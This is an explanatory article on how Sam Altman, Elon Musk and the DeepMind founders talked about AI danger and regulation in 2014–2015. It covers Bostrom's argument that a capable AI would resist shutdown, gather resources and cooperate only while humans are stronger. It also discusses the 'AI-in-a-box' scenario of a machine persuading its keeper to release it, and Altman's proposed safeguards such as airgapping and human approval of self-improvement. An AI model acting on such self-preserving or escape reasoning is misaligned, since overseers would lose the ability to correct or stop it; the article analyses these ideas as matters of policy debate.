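# What future AI lab founders said about AI danger and regulation in 2014 and 2015, and how their later conduct compares

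## Who were the future AI lab founders in 2014 and 2015, and what were they warning about?

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman each founded or came to lead a large AI company. In 2014 and 2015, all five publicly urged caution with AI. Altman and Musk used the strongest language and described AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future.

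The future founders were warning about machines that nobody had built. Researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. Altman wrote about superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), a machine more capable than humans.

The period runs from January 2014, when Google bought the London company DeepMind, to 11 December 2015, when OpenAI launched with Altman and Musk as co-chairs, as Fortune (2015) reported. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman had been running DeepMind since 2010, but Altman and Musk had no AI lab until OpenAI launched.

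### The five people and their jobs

Altman worked at Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches start-ups. Its co-founder Paul Graham named him president on 21 February 2014. In *Sam Altman for President*, Graham (2014) wrote that the firm had to grow and that Altman was better suited than he was to grow it. Altman therefore wrote about AI as an investor, not as a researcher. He later co-founded OpenAI and became its chief executive in 2019.

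Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He had already invested in Vicarious, an AI start-up, and said he did so to keep an eye on the risks, according to CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk. Musk joined CSER's advisory board in 2014. He co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind. Hassabis had been a child chess prodigy and video game designer before taking a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, according to a profile by Edge, an online magazine of essays by scientists. Google confirmed on 27 January 2014 that it had bought DeepMind, but did not give a price. AFP (2014), in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, put it at $400 million to $500 million, while a Guardian headline listed by CBMM (2014), an MIT research centre that had DeepMind as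 a partner, gave a higher figure of £400 million.

After the sale, Hassabis became a vice president of engineering at Google and led its work on general AI. Suleyman was head of applied AI, and Legg's 2015 byline listed him only as an AI researcher. So all three spoke as employees of one of the richest companies in the field. Hassabis became chief executive of the enlarged Google DeepMind in 2023, with Legg as its chief AGI scientist. Suleyman left Google, co-founded Inflection AI in 2022 and began running Microsoft AI in 2024.

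### What AI could do then

DeepMind's main demonstration was a program that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave a neural network only the pixels on the screen, the score, the list of possible moves and a signal when a game ended. The network used the last four frames to estimate how much score would eventually follow from each move. It usually took the move with the highest estimate, but occasionally moved at random to try something new. Training pushed each estimate towards the reward just received plus the slightly discounted value of the best next move. The researchers also stored old moves and trained on random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too alike to learn from efficiently.

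A single design with the same settings played seven games, beating every earlier method on six of them and a human expert on three. By February 2015 the system was playing 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that it did better than earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of them and passed 75 per cent of a professional player's level on more than half. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it learned on its own to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball would knock out bricks from behind.

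Image captioning was also new. In November 2014, *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) described a system that joined a network that recognises images to one that writes a sentence word by word. On a measure of how far the words of its captions overlapped with those of captions written by people, the system scored 59 on one photo collection, against 25 for the best earlier system and about 69 for humans. But when human judges rated captions for another collection on a scale of 1 to 4, they gave the system's captions an average of 2.37 and the human captions 3.89. In 80 per cent of cases, the system's top-ranked caption already appeared in its training data.

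The DeepMind founders were impressed by how general the methods were, since the Atari program had no built-in knowledge of any particular game. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote that the "AI winter", a long period of disappointment and thin funding, was over. In *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, the AI scientist Steve Omohundro (2015) saw the billions of dollars that large corporations had just invested as the mark of a new era.

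Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, told people to relax about AI. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), published on Robohub, he granted that deep learning could pick out pictures of cats, but argued that the machine did not know what a cat was and that nothing in the method gave it intentions. An AI able to do deliberate harm would need intentions, an understanding of people and something like hands, and Brooks expected that to take centuries. He argued that more computing power alone would not be enough, and noted that people had been flying for over a hundred years before engineers worked out how to land a winged craft on a branch. Brooks (2015) used the title *Mistaking Performance For Competence* to describe the error of assuming that a machine that performs a task also understands it.

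Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, had a more technical reason for doubt. Translation programs had processed more paired English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime but still translated worse than people. Ng concluded that human learning must work quite differently. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars.

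In *Technology predictions*, Altman listed the opinion that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous" among famous failed predictions, next to the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power in 1933. He was mocking the opinion more than arguing against it, and in the same list he also made fun of overconfident optimists who were sure that bitcoin would reach $10,000 by the end of 2014.

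On dates, surveyed experts were closer to the worried side than to Brooks. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* reports the results of a 2012 and 2013 survey on when machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance by 2022 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. However, only 31 per cent of those approached replied, and Brooks had fair grounds for doubting such predictions in general. He cited a study of 95 predictions made since 1950, in which experts did no better than amateurs and tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction.

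### Bostrom's argument

Brooks was answering a fear of malevolent machines, but the most influential argument of those years did not depend on malevolence. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made it in *Superintelligence*, which came out in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September, according to Wikipedia's article on the book. He used "superintelligence" to mean a system far beyond human ability in virtually every area.

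Bostrom had published the core of the argument two years earlier in a short paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which the steps below follow. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post about the book on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, found little difference between the paper's version of the first step and the book's.

1. Intelligence does not determine goals. Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and such skill can serve almost any final goal. A very capable machine might aim at nothing except calculating more digits of pi.
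2. Almost any goal supplies reasons to pursue the same few intermediate ones. A system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, if nobody alters its goal, if it becomes smarter, and if it has better technology and more resources. It need not value its own survival for its own sake.
3. A modest goal does not reliably remove those reasons. A machine that had to make just 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources in order to check, again and again, that there really were 32.
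4. Humans could get in the way. They might switch the machine off, and they are also made of, and live among, matter that it could use.
5. Good behaviour early on proves little. Cooperation may serve the machine's goal while humans are stronger and stop serving it later.

A machine could cause human extinction without hating people. In *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the Düsseldorf philosopher Thorn describes a machine that uses human bodies as a convenient supply of atoms while it works on pi. Thorn also covers the book's remedies. Engineers could confine the machine or fit it with tripwires that shut it down, but Bostrom thought such measures might well fail. They could instead give it goals that include concern for people, but nobody knew how to specify those goals.

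The steps show that a capable machine could have a reason to do harm, but not that it would have the power to do it. For that, Bostrom relied on a further claim, that one AI project might improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, and critics focused on this claim. Brundage (2015) collected the main objections in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. The economist Robin Hanson saw no way for one project to outrun everyone else, since intelligence consists of many separate skills and innovation is spread across many groups. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, found surprisingly little evidence that more spending on a technology makes it advance faster, a relationship that Bostrom's account of rapid growth relied on. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who later became a prominent voice on AI risk, suspected that rising complexity might be a barrier for both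 machines and humans.

Bostrom limited his claims. His 2012 paper is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers will build, and he concedes in it that the case for unlimited expansion is less clear when a machine has rivals of similar power. His argument also didn't depend on short timelines. Brundage complained that newspaper pieces kept rebutting Bostrom and Musk by listing the weaknesses of current AI, when their point was that the safety problem might be hard enough to justify starting decades ahead. Ng's joke about Mars has the same weakness, because it is a sound objection only if preparation is quick or nothing useful can be done early. Ng did believe that nothing useful could be done early, which was a respectable position in 2014 because the safety research Bostrom wanted hardly existed.

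### From Google's purchase of DeepMind to the eve of OpenAI

- **27 January 2014:** Google confirms that it has bought DeepMind.
- **21 February 2014:** Y Combinator announces Altman as its next president.
- **June 2014:** Musk speaks of AI's dangers on the television channel CNBC, in an interview that The NESS's *The Future Threat of AI* (2014), a post on a sceptics' blog, quotes.
- **3 July 2014:** *Superintelligence* appears in Britain. Musk recommends it on Twitter within weeks.
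- **October 2014:** Musk tells students at MIT that with AI "we're summoning the demon".
- **December 2014:** The physicist Stephen Hawking tells the BBC that full AI could end the human race.
- **January 2015:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, publishes an open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI. Musk gives $10 million for such research.
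- **February and March 2015:** DeepMind publishes its results on 49 Atari games in *Nature*. Altman posts a two-part essay on machine intelligence.
- **May and June 2015:** Altman and Musk discuss a new AI lab in private and, in June, a letter on AI regulation.
- **July 2015:** A second open letter calls for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

### Warnings, forecasts, proposals and promises

Later conduct can contradict some of these statements but not others. Altman opened *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) by calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. This warning committed him to very little, because someone who believes it might stay away from the technology, press for laws, or try to build it first and more carefully than others would. Founding an AI lab after writing this is odd, but it does not prove that he was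 lying.

Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman forecast in 2015 that human-level AI was not around the corner and would take a generation of researchers. They added that the wait would give the field time to work on safety and ethics. Getting a date wrong is no sign of bad faith, but their reassurance depended on the date, so it is fair to ask what they did when it moved closer.

Musk said at MIT that he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level". His response to actual bills is the natural test of this proposal, but a loose one, because the proposal was so vague that he could oppose nearly any particular law without contradicting it.

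Promises are the easiest statements to check. In January 2014 The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* relayed a report that Google was setting up an AI ethics board as part of the deal, and Splinter's article says that Hassabis had made the board a requirement of the sale. We can check whether the board was formed and did any work. But the promise was Google's, so if Google broke it, the failure would be primarily Google's, and the founders would be judged on how they responded.

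Altman's essays are also hard to compare with OpenAI's later conduct, because he published them under his own name about nine months before the company existed. They were not company promises, and they did not bind the directors, investors and lawyers OpenAI later acquired. The essays show what Altman thought in early 2015, or what he wanted readers to believe he thought. His public writing alone is not enough to tell which, so his private messages to Musk from the same year matter.

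## What did Sam Altman's 2015 essays argue, and what laws did they propose?

Altman published his two essays on machine intelligence while he was president of Y Combinator. Part 1, on why people should fear superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), appeared on 25 February 2015, according to the wiki *Timeline of OpenAI*. He promised part 2, on what governments should do, for the following day, but press coverage indicates that it came out between 2 and 6 March. VentureBeat, a technology news site, covered part 2 on the day it appeared and placed part 1 in the previous week. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), published on Friday 6 March, placed part 2 in that same week.

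Altman had meant to write only about regulation, but after a few people read his drafts, he decided he had to explain the danger first. At the end of *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he thanked seven readers, "especially Dario". This was Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. The wording suggests that Amodei helped more than the others, but it doesn't show which ideas were his or whether he agreed with the proposals. *Timeline of OpenAI* records that he also went to a dinner Altman held around July 2015 to talk about starting an AI lab. Another of the seven readers, Luke Muehlhauser, ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that worked on AI risk.

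### Earlier posts

Altman had already asked for AI regulation in *Policy for Growth and Innovation*, a list of advice for the US government on subjects from education to housing. He recommended reducing regulation, objecting that a new drug takes an average of ten years and $2.5 billion to reach the market. But he wanted "a lot more" regulation in certain areas. He gave AI development as his example but didn't go into detail.

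In *The Software Revolution*, published in February 2015, Altman wrote that software would create wealth and destroy jobs, and that it would also give small groups the kind of power that only nations used to have. He thought people had drawn the wrong lesson from the atomic bomb. Few countries can build one, mainly because enriching uranium takes so much energy, and he expected AI to have no such bottleneck. He thought a few hundred people in an office, with only laptops, might be enough to develop an AI that could end human life.

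Altman's guess about laptops was wrong. The most capable AI turned out to need industrial amounts of electricity, as enriching uranium does, and sites that use that much power are easier for a government to find than an office full of laptops. By September 2025, in *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week.

Altman did not think anyone could outlaw the knowledge or stop technological progress. He recommended putting "sensible safeguards" into law and working to keep the good side's technology ahead of the bad side's. He suggested that if someone could make a bad AI, maybe others could make a good one to stop it. He published this argument for both regulating and building AI ten months before OpenAI launched.

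### The case for fear

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called SMI the greatest threat because it could kill everyone. He thought an engineered virus with a long incubation period was more certain to happen, but wrote that it would probably leave survivors and that people already feared such a virus.

Altman followed Nick Bostrom's argument about indifferent machines in explaining how this might happen, and he called Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic. He compared the machine's indifference to ours when we wash our hands, which we do without any ill will towards the bacteria.

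Altman also noted that most AI programs have what he called a fitness function, a measure the program tries to maximize. He expected that someone would eventually give a program the fitness function "survive and reproduce". He agreed with Bostrom that even if nobody did, survival would be useful for many other goals. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had also learned that programs often satisfy their fitness function in ways nobody predicted. DeepMind's Atari player did this harmlessly in Breakout. Its designers had asked only for a high score, and it dug a tunnel through the wall to get one.

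A program that surprises its programmer is still a long way from one that can wipe out humanity. Altman didn't explain how a machine would get that much power, beyond his belief that progress could be very fast. He also wondered whether surviving superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) was possible at all. One of his favourite explanations for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations, was that biological intelligence always builds machines that destroy it. He presented this as speculation. The machines should also be visible to us, so he had to suppose that they hide "for some reason".

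### How fast, and how soon

Altman thought progress might look slow and then "go vertical", although he allowed that it might be so gradual that people would barely notice. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called progress a double exponential function. He reasoned that human-written programs and computing power were improving exponentially, and that self-improving software would improve exponentially too.

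Those trends do not produce a double exponential by themselves. If two quantities each double every year, their product quadruples every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. Starting from 1, it reaches 4⁵, or 1,024, after five years. In a double exponential, the exponent itself grows exponentially. The function 2^(2^t) starts at 2 and reaches 2³², about 4.3 billion, after five years. For growth like that, each improvement has to speed up later ones enough that the growth rate itself keeps rising exponentially. Self-improving software might do this, but Altman gave no evidence that it would.

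He used the phrase again in *The Merge* (2017), this time because hardware and the number of smart people working on AI were both growing exponentially. Multiplying the two also gives only a single exponential. His practical warning doesn't depend on this distinction, since ordinary exponential growth is enough to surprise anyone who expects linear progress.

Altman said it was hard to have a strong opinion about whether machine intelligence was ten or a hundred years away. He gave several reasons not to be reassured by the weaknesses of AI systems at the time. Once a machine has solved a problem, people tend to decide it was never hard, as they did with chess. Human brains look much like chimpanzee brains but can do far more, so a small change in design might matter a great deal. Human intelligence might also come from a handful of algorithms running on a lot of computing power, in which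 case researchers could be one algorithm away from it, or completely off track.

He conceded that 40 years of work had brought little progress on learning and creativity, and that simple search with a lot of computing power had worked better than expected. He ended part 1 by criticising people who thought SMI would be dangerous but would never happen or was definitely very far off. A week later he wrote that SMI was "probably still decades away", which is compatible with that criticism because he was objecting to their certainty.

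In a footnote to part 2, Altman explained how readers could estimate the date themselves, by working out when a computer would have enough memory and speed to simulate a brain. He told them to assume that a brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and that the average neuron fires 5 times a second.

Each time a neuron fires, it sends a signal across its synapses, about 1,000 of them on these figures. The number of signals per second in the whole brain is therefore:

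10¹⁴ synapses × 5 firings a second = 5 × 10¹⁴ events a second

Altman left out how many computer operations it takes to simulate one event, and the date depends on that number. If a synapse only multiplies a signal by a fixed weight and adds the result to a total, one or two operations are enough. If its chemistry and changing voltage matter, a simulation might need thousands of operations or many more.

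The fastest supercomputer of early 2015, China's Tianhe-2, performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The table assumes the fastest machine's speed doubles every two years after that.

| Operations per event | Operations needed per second | When the fastest machine reaches this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | Before 2015 |
| 100 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | About 2016 |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | About 2029 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10²⁰ | About 2043 |

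Every extra factor of 100 adds about 13 years, so the footnote can support the view that the hardware already existed or that it was almost 30 years away. Memory was less of an obstacle, because storing one four-byte number for each synapse would take 400 terabytes.

Altman recognised that a fast enough computer would still need the right program. In the same footnote he wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, had done better than he expected, and he gave image captioning and Atari games as examples. He saw unsupervised learning, which is learning from unlabelled data, as the weak point and thought it was probably critical. A program that reaches human ability without copying the brain might also need far less computing power than a simulation, so it could arrive before the estimated date.

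### The five proposals

Altman wanted the US government "and all other governments" to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). He wrote that regulation would ideally slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys, but he did not say how a regulator would tell them apart. He expected the first serious dangers to come from people and SMI working together. He wanted rules to cover both people who deliberately misuse machine intelligence, for example to attack financial markets or air traffic control, and developers who build SMI that then behaves unpredictably.

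He thought the job needed a new agency, because the US government had "broken all trust with the tech community" over the previous couple of years. Dataconomy took this to refer to the conduct of US intelligence. Altman did not say what powers the agency should have. He cited the US government's classification of SILEX, a privately developed way of enriching uranium with lasers, as a precedent for strong measures.

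Altman then listed five things that regulation should do:

1. Observe progress. Governments would look for groups anywhere in the world that were training a significant machine intelligence or already getting help from one. Companies working on SMI would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how.
2. Require safeguards during development. Beyond "a certain checkpoint", developers might have to work only on airgapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. Self-improving software might need human intervention before each new iteration, and third parties might have to review parts of the code.
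3. Set operating rules for the first SMI. It must not harm humanity, directly or indirectly. It should detect other SMI projects but take no action against them. Otherwise it should have no effect on the world.
4. Provide a lot of research funding for groups that comply, especially those working on safety.
5. Provide a longer-term framework for living safely and happily alongside SMI. The most optimistic version he could think of was some kind of merger between humans and machines, but he saw no need to work it out immediately.

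Altman's most practical proposal was that companies demonstrate their systems to regulators. Officials don't need a theory of intelligence to watch a system work, and companies can keep their trade secrets. But a company that runs its own demonstration decides what officials see, and Altman did not ask for independent tests.

Altman was not optimistic that the safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, because he thought humans would always be the weak link. He cited the "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments, in which a machine that can only talk persuades its keeper to let it out. He still thought the safeguards were worth trying, and said that making them work would take a huge amount of research, almost entirely separate from the work then going on in AI.

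Human approval of each iteration is the safeguard that best fits the danger Altman described in part 1. If software can improve itself in a rapid loop, requiring a person to approve every round slows the loop to human speed. If a system could revise itself in an hour and a proper review took a week, progress would be about 170 times slower. But Altman also wanted regulation to cause "minimal drag on innovation", while accepting that some drag was unavoidable. Quick approvals would keep the drag small but would hardly count as a check.

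A reviewer can discover few of a neural network's abilities by reading its code, because what the network has learned is stored in numbers adjusted during training. DeepMind used the same design for every Atari game, so a reviewer could have read all of the code without finding out how the program would play Breakout.

The operating rules in the third proposal are hard to reconcile. Altman equated the first with the "zeroth law" of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, but Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let humanity come to harm through inaction. A machine that followed Asimov's law could not ignore a dangerous rival, but Altman's second rule requires it to. Taken literally, the second and third rules would also stop the machine from warning anyone about what it had detected. Only weeks earlier, in *The Software Revolution*, Altman had hoped that a good AI would stop a bad one, which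 these two rules would forbid. He admitted that nobody knew how to implement any of the rules.

Altman wrote more about the merger of humans and machines in *The Merge*, two years after OpenAI's launch. He called a merger probably the best case for humanity, arguing that two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict. It could involve electrodes in the brain or close friendship with a chatbot, and he believed it had already begun with phones and social media. The essay expresses a hope about the future more than something a law could require.

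Altman proposed no licences, penalties or deadlines, and he did not say where the checkpoint for stricter rules should be. He expected commentators to complain that the list was not specific enough and agreed that it wasn't, but he meant it to start a conversation. It is therefore hard to judge his later conduct against the proposals in detail, though a few are definite enough to compare with OpenAI's later positions: a new agency, demonstrations to regulators, outside review and public money for safety research.

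### Would regulation help other countries or rule-breakers?

Some people feared that regulation would slow progress in the United States and let another country develop SMI first. Altman replied that "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to overcome US companies' huge head start and density of talent. He also wanted every government to adopt similar rules, which would remove the disadvantage.

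His earlier posts give reasons to doubt the reply. In *Policy for Growth and Innovation*, Altman reported that four companies he worked with had moved at least partly out of the United States in 2014 in search of friendlier rules, three because of regulatory violations or uncertainty and one because of export restrictions. In *China*, he wrote that the United States had become less competitive and warned that it would not work for governments to play by totally separate rules in such an interconnected world. He gave the example of Chinese factories that could undercut American ones by ignoring environmental regulations.

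These posts don't refute him, because an AI lab depends on a small number of researchers, and in 2015 many of the best worked for US companies. But his reply holds only for light regulation. It would not hold for a strict version of his own safeguards, such as a slow review of every iteration, unless other countries adopted the same rules, and he offered no plan for getting them to.

Some readers raised a related objection, that regulation gives an advantage to people willing to break the rules. Altman had anticipated part of this, because he thought SMI would probably come from a group of very smart people with a lot of resources, not from one person working alone in a garage. Such a group needs money, and most venture firms and large technology companies do not want to break major laws. His other proposals would also help, because they would fund research by groups that comply and have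 governments look for secret projects.

Breaking the rules speeds up a project only if the consequences delay it less than compliance would. Suppose a project takes ten years and compliance adds one more. A group that ignores the rules finishes sooner unless losing investors, staff and public funding delays it by more than a year, as it probably would for a company that relies on outside investors. Even the few hundred people with laptops in *The Software Revolution* would need salaries, and 300 people at $200,000 each would cost $60 million a year.

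Altman's reliance on investors answers the objection for start-ups and large companies, but not for governments, which do not need venture capital. He expected governments to have more resources than any private company once they took SMI seriously, but he did not say who would regulate a government's own project. He also believed that what happened with the first SMI would be very important, so even a short lead for a secret state programme would matter.

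As an alternative, readers suggested that AI researchers set up their own regulatory bodies and ask governments to give them power. Researchers would understand the technology better than most officials. But until governments acted, such bodies could not bind anyone who refused to join. They would also carry an obvious risk of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it is meant to restrain. Altman had suggested an idea with the same risk in *Policy for Growth and Innovation*. He thought regulators mostly advanced their careers by saying no, so it might help to pay them with some form of equity in what they regulate. An AI regulator paid this way would get richer as the AI companies grew. Altman did not repeat the idea in part 2.

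### How the press and readers responded

The press treated Altman as one more famous name worried about AI. Dataconomy put "bandwagon" in its headline, and both it and VentureBeat mentioned Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Musk had asked for regulatory oversight before Altman, in October 2014, but only in general terms, whereas Altman listed measures. Both outlets mostly summarised his list without asking whether it would work.

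VentureBeat also got some of the proposals wrong. It described the first as a system for measuring the benefit of machine intelligence, but Altman wanted governments to watch for groups developing it. It suggested that he might want standards for disclosing research, but then quoted his statement that companies should not have to disclose their methods. It did notice that he had set no date for any of the proposals.

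Readers seem to have been more interested in the proposals than in the argument for them. The counters on Altman's blog show 844 responses to part 2 and 174 to part 1, nearly all of them upvotes. Some readers already interested in AI risk thought the safeguards sounded sensible. *The Software Revolution* had impressed them less. One was glad to see AI safety get attention but found the essay's discussion of jobs and concentrated power mundane and its strategy inadequate.

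### "The end of the world" and "great companies"

Altman made his best-known 2015 remark about AI on 4 June at Airbnb's Open Air 2015 conference, where he spoke on stage with Mike Curtis, the company's vice president of engineering. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, reported the same day that Altman had said "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies".

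TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* quotes a longer version, in which Altman says that AI will "sort of" lead to the end of the world and that the great companies will be "created with serious machine learning". The extra words sound like ordinary speech, so Weinberger probably tidied the sentence. Both versions mean the same thing. Many people now share only the first half, without the date, as Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* points out.

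Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, took the line as at least partly a joke, which seems right. Tom's Guide denied that it was a forecast at all, but that is hard to reconcile with his essays. Three months earlier, Altman had written in earnest that SMI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence and that a good outcome was not "the default case". "Probably most likely" puts the chance of disaster above one half, an estimate he had not given in writing, but it would be a mistake to treat an offhand line as a considered probability.

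At the same event, Altman said that if he were Barack Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to research and development on AI safety. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, noted that this was four orders of magnitude more than the institute's own grant programme. The proposal was hypothetical and concerned public money, but Altman also told the audience that he had recently invested in a company doing "AI safety research", according to Weinberger, who did not name the company or give the amount.

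By then, Altman was already discussing a new AI lab with Musk in private.

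## What did Elon Musk say about AI in 2014 and 2015, and what did he ask of governments?

Elon Musk gave his warnings about AI in interviews, tweets and answers to audience questions, and published no essay on it comparable to Altman's. His best-known request to governments was one tentative sentence at MIT in October 2014. He was more definite about research, giving $10 million in January 2015 to a programme on keeping AI beneficial.

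### Why he invested in DeepMind and Vicarious

According to Weiss's *Elon Musk* (2014), Musk explained his AI investments on CNBC on 17 June 2014. The radio host Glenn Beck's website (2014) published part of the transcript. An interviewer asked Musk why he had invested in Vicarious when he put money into almost nothing outside his own companies. Musk replied that he had also invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and that he was not mainly after a return. He liked to "just keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence", because he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome".

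When the interviewers asked what danger he meant, Musk mentioned the *Terminator* films and pointed out that the people who build the AI in them don't expect it to turn out as it does. Asked what anyone could do about it, he said "I don't know." He also said that "we should try to make sure the outcomes are good, not bad", as Fortune (2017) reported. He didn't think people could escape to Mars, because AI would "chase us there pretty quickly", according to Consumerist's *Elon Musk Cites ‘Terminator’ As A Reason To “Keep An Eye On” Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

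Musk's explanation is believable because investors often learn things that outsiders cannot. But his money also helped to build the technology that worried him. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that Musk, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher invested $40 million in Vicarious, which planned to build an artificial brain that could think like a person. Watching a company also doesn't give an investor control over it, and Google had owned DeepMind for five months by the time of the interview.

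Musk gave the same reason in an undated video, *Artificial Intelligence is scary. Elon Musk explains why*, and described the danger more carefully. He worried less about a walking, talking robot than about "a huge server bank in a dark vault somewhere", for which a robot might be no more than a finger. Its builders might have given the machine a "bad utility function", meaning the wrong thing to maximise, and it would then do exactly what they had told it.

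### Nuclear weapons and spam filters

On 2 August 2014, Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." He also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which argues that a superintelligence could threaten human existence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*.

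Musk's remarks two months later, at a Vanity Fair conference in San Francisco, clearly show Bostrom's influence. Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, reported on 9 October that Musk told the writer Walter Isaacson that nobody realised how quickly AI was advancing. Musk was particularly worried about a machine that keeps improving itself while pursuing a goal that is bad for people. His example was a program for getting rid of spam email. If it became capable enough, it might work out that humans send the spam and that getting rid of them is the surest way to stop it.

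The example has the same structure as Bostrom's paperclip machine. Like Altman's essay four months later, it does not explain how the program would get the power to do harm.

### "Summoning the demon"

Musk made his most famous remark about AI on 24 October 2014, at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department. Jaime Peraire, the department's head, interviewed him on stage. Most of the conversation was about rockets, Mars, Tesla's cars and hyperloops, according to *Elon Musk Interviewed at MIT Centennial Celebration, October 2014*.

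An audience member asked Musk whether he planned to enter the field of AI, what he thought of it, and whether it was close to ready. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* transcribed his answer. He said that people should be very careful with AI, and that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". He was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international, to make sure that "we don't do something very foolish". He then said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He reminded the audience of stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and said that it "doesn't work out".

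The questioner joked that there would be no HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, on the way to Mars. Musk replied that HAL would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what he had in mind. Live Science reported that he was still so preoccupied with the subject that he had to ask the next person to repeat her question.

In his remark about the demon, Musk was mocking the man who is sure of his holy water. Many people quote only the line about the demon, which makes it sound like a claim that AI is evil. He had made a similar point on CNBC about the people who build the AI in *Terminator*. He was criticizing developers' overconfidence, and the criticism would apply to a well-meaning developer as much as to a reckless one. He did not answer the question about entering the field himself, and less than 14 months later he was co-chair of OpenAI.

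### What he asked of governments

Musk hedged his request, saying he was "inclined" to want "some regulatory oversight", "maybe" at the national and international level. He did not name an agency, new or existing, or say what rules it should enforce, whom it should oversee, or what an AI system would have to be able to do before officials stepped in. His wording would cover both an office that reads company reports once a year and an international body with the power to shut a project down.

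Press coverage made Musk's request sound firmer than it was. Three days after the symposium, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) reported in TIME that he had called for an international regulatory framework, though he had not mentioned one. Musk was answering a question at an aerospace event, so it would be unfair to expect a draft law, but he did not follow up with a published plan like the one Altman released in March 2015. He did privately discuss a letter on AI regulation with Altman that June.

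### The deleted comment on Edge

On 14 November 2014, the online magazine Edge published *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, had read news reports about the warnings from Musk and Stephen Hawking and thought they confused the issue. Musk's reply appeared below the piece but, according to Business Insider's *ELON MUSK*, disappeared within minutes of his posting it. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* reported that, according to a spokesperson, Musk had written it in an email and had not meant it for publication.

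Readers had already saved copies, including one in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Musk wrote that progress in AI, excluding narrow AI built for a single task, was "incredibly fast" and "close to exponential", and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind could have no idea how fast it was. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. He said the leading companies recognised the danger, but he was not convinced by their belief that they could control digital superintelligences and prevent bad ones "from escaping into the Internet".

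Business Insider ran the headline "Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years", but Musk had not said that. He had written about a risk of "something seriously dangerous", which could cover anything from a serious accident to human extinction. Still, his timeline of five to ten years was far shorter than most experts expected. He cited DeepMind as evidence for it, but a few months later the company's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, wrote publicly that human-level AI would take a generation of researchers.

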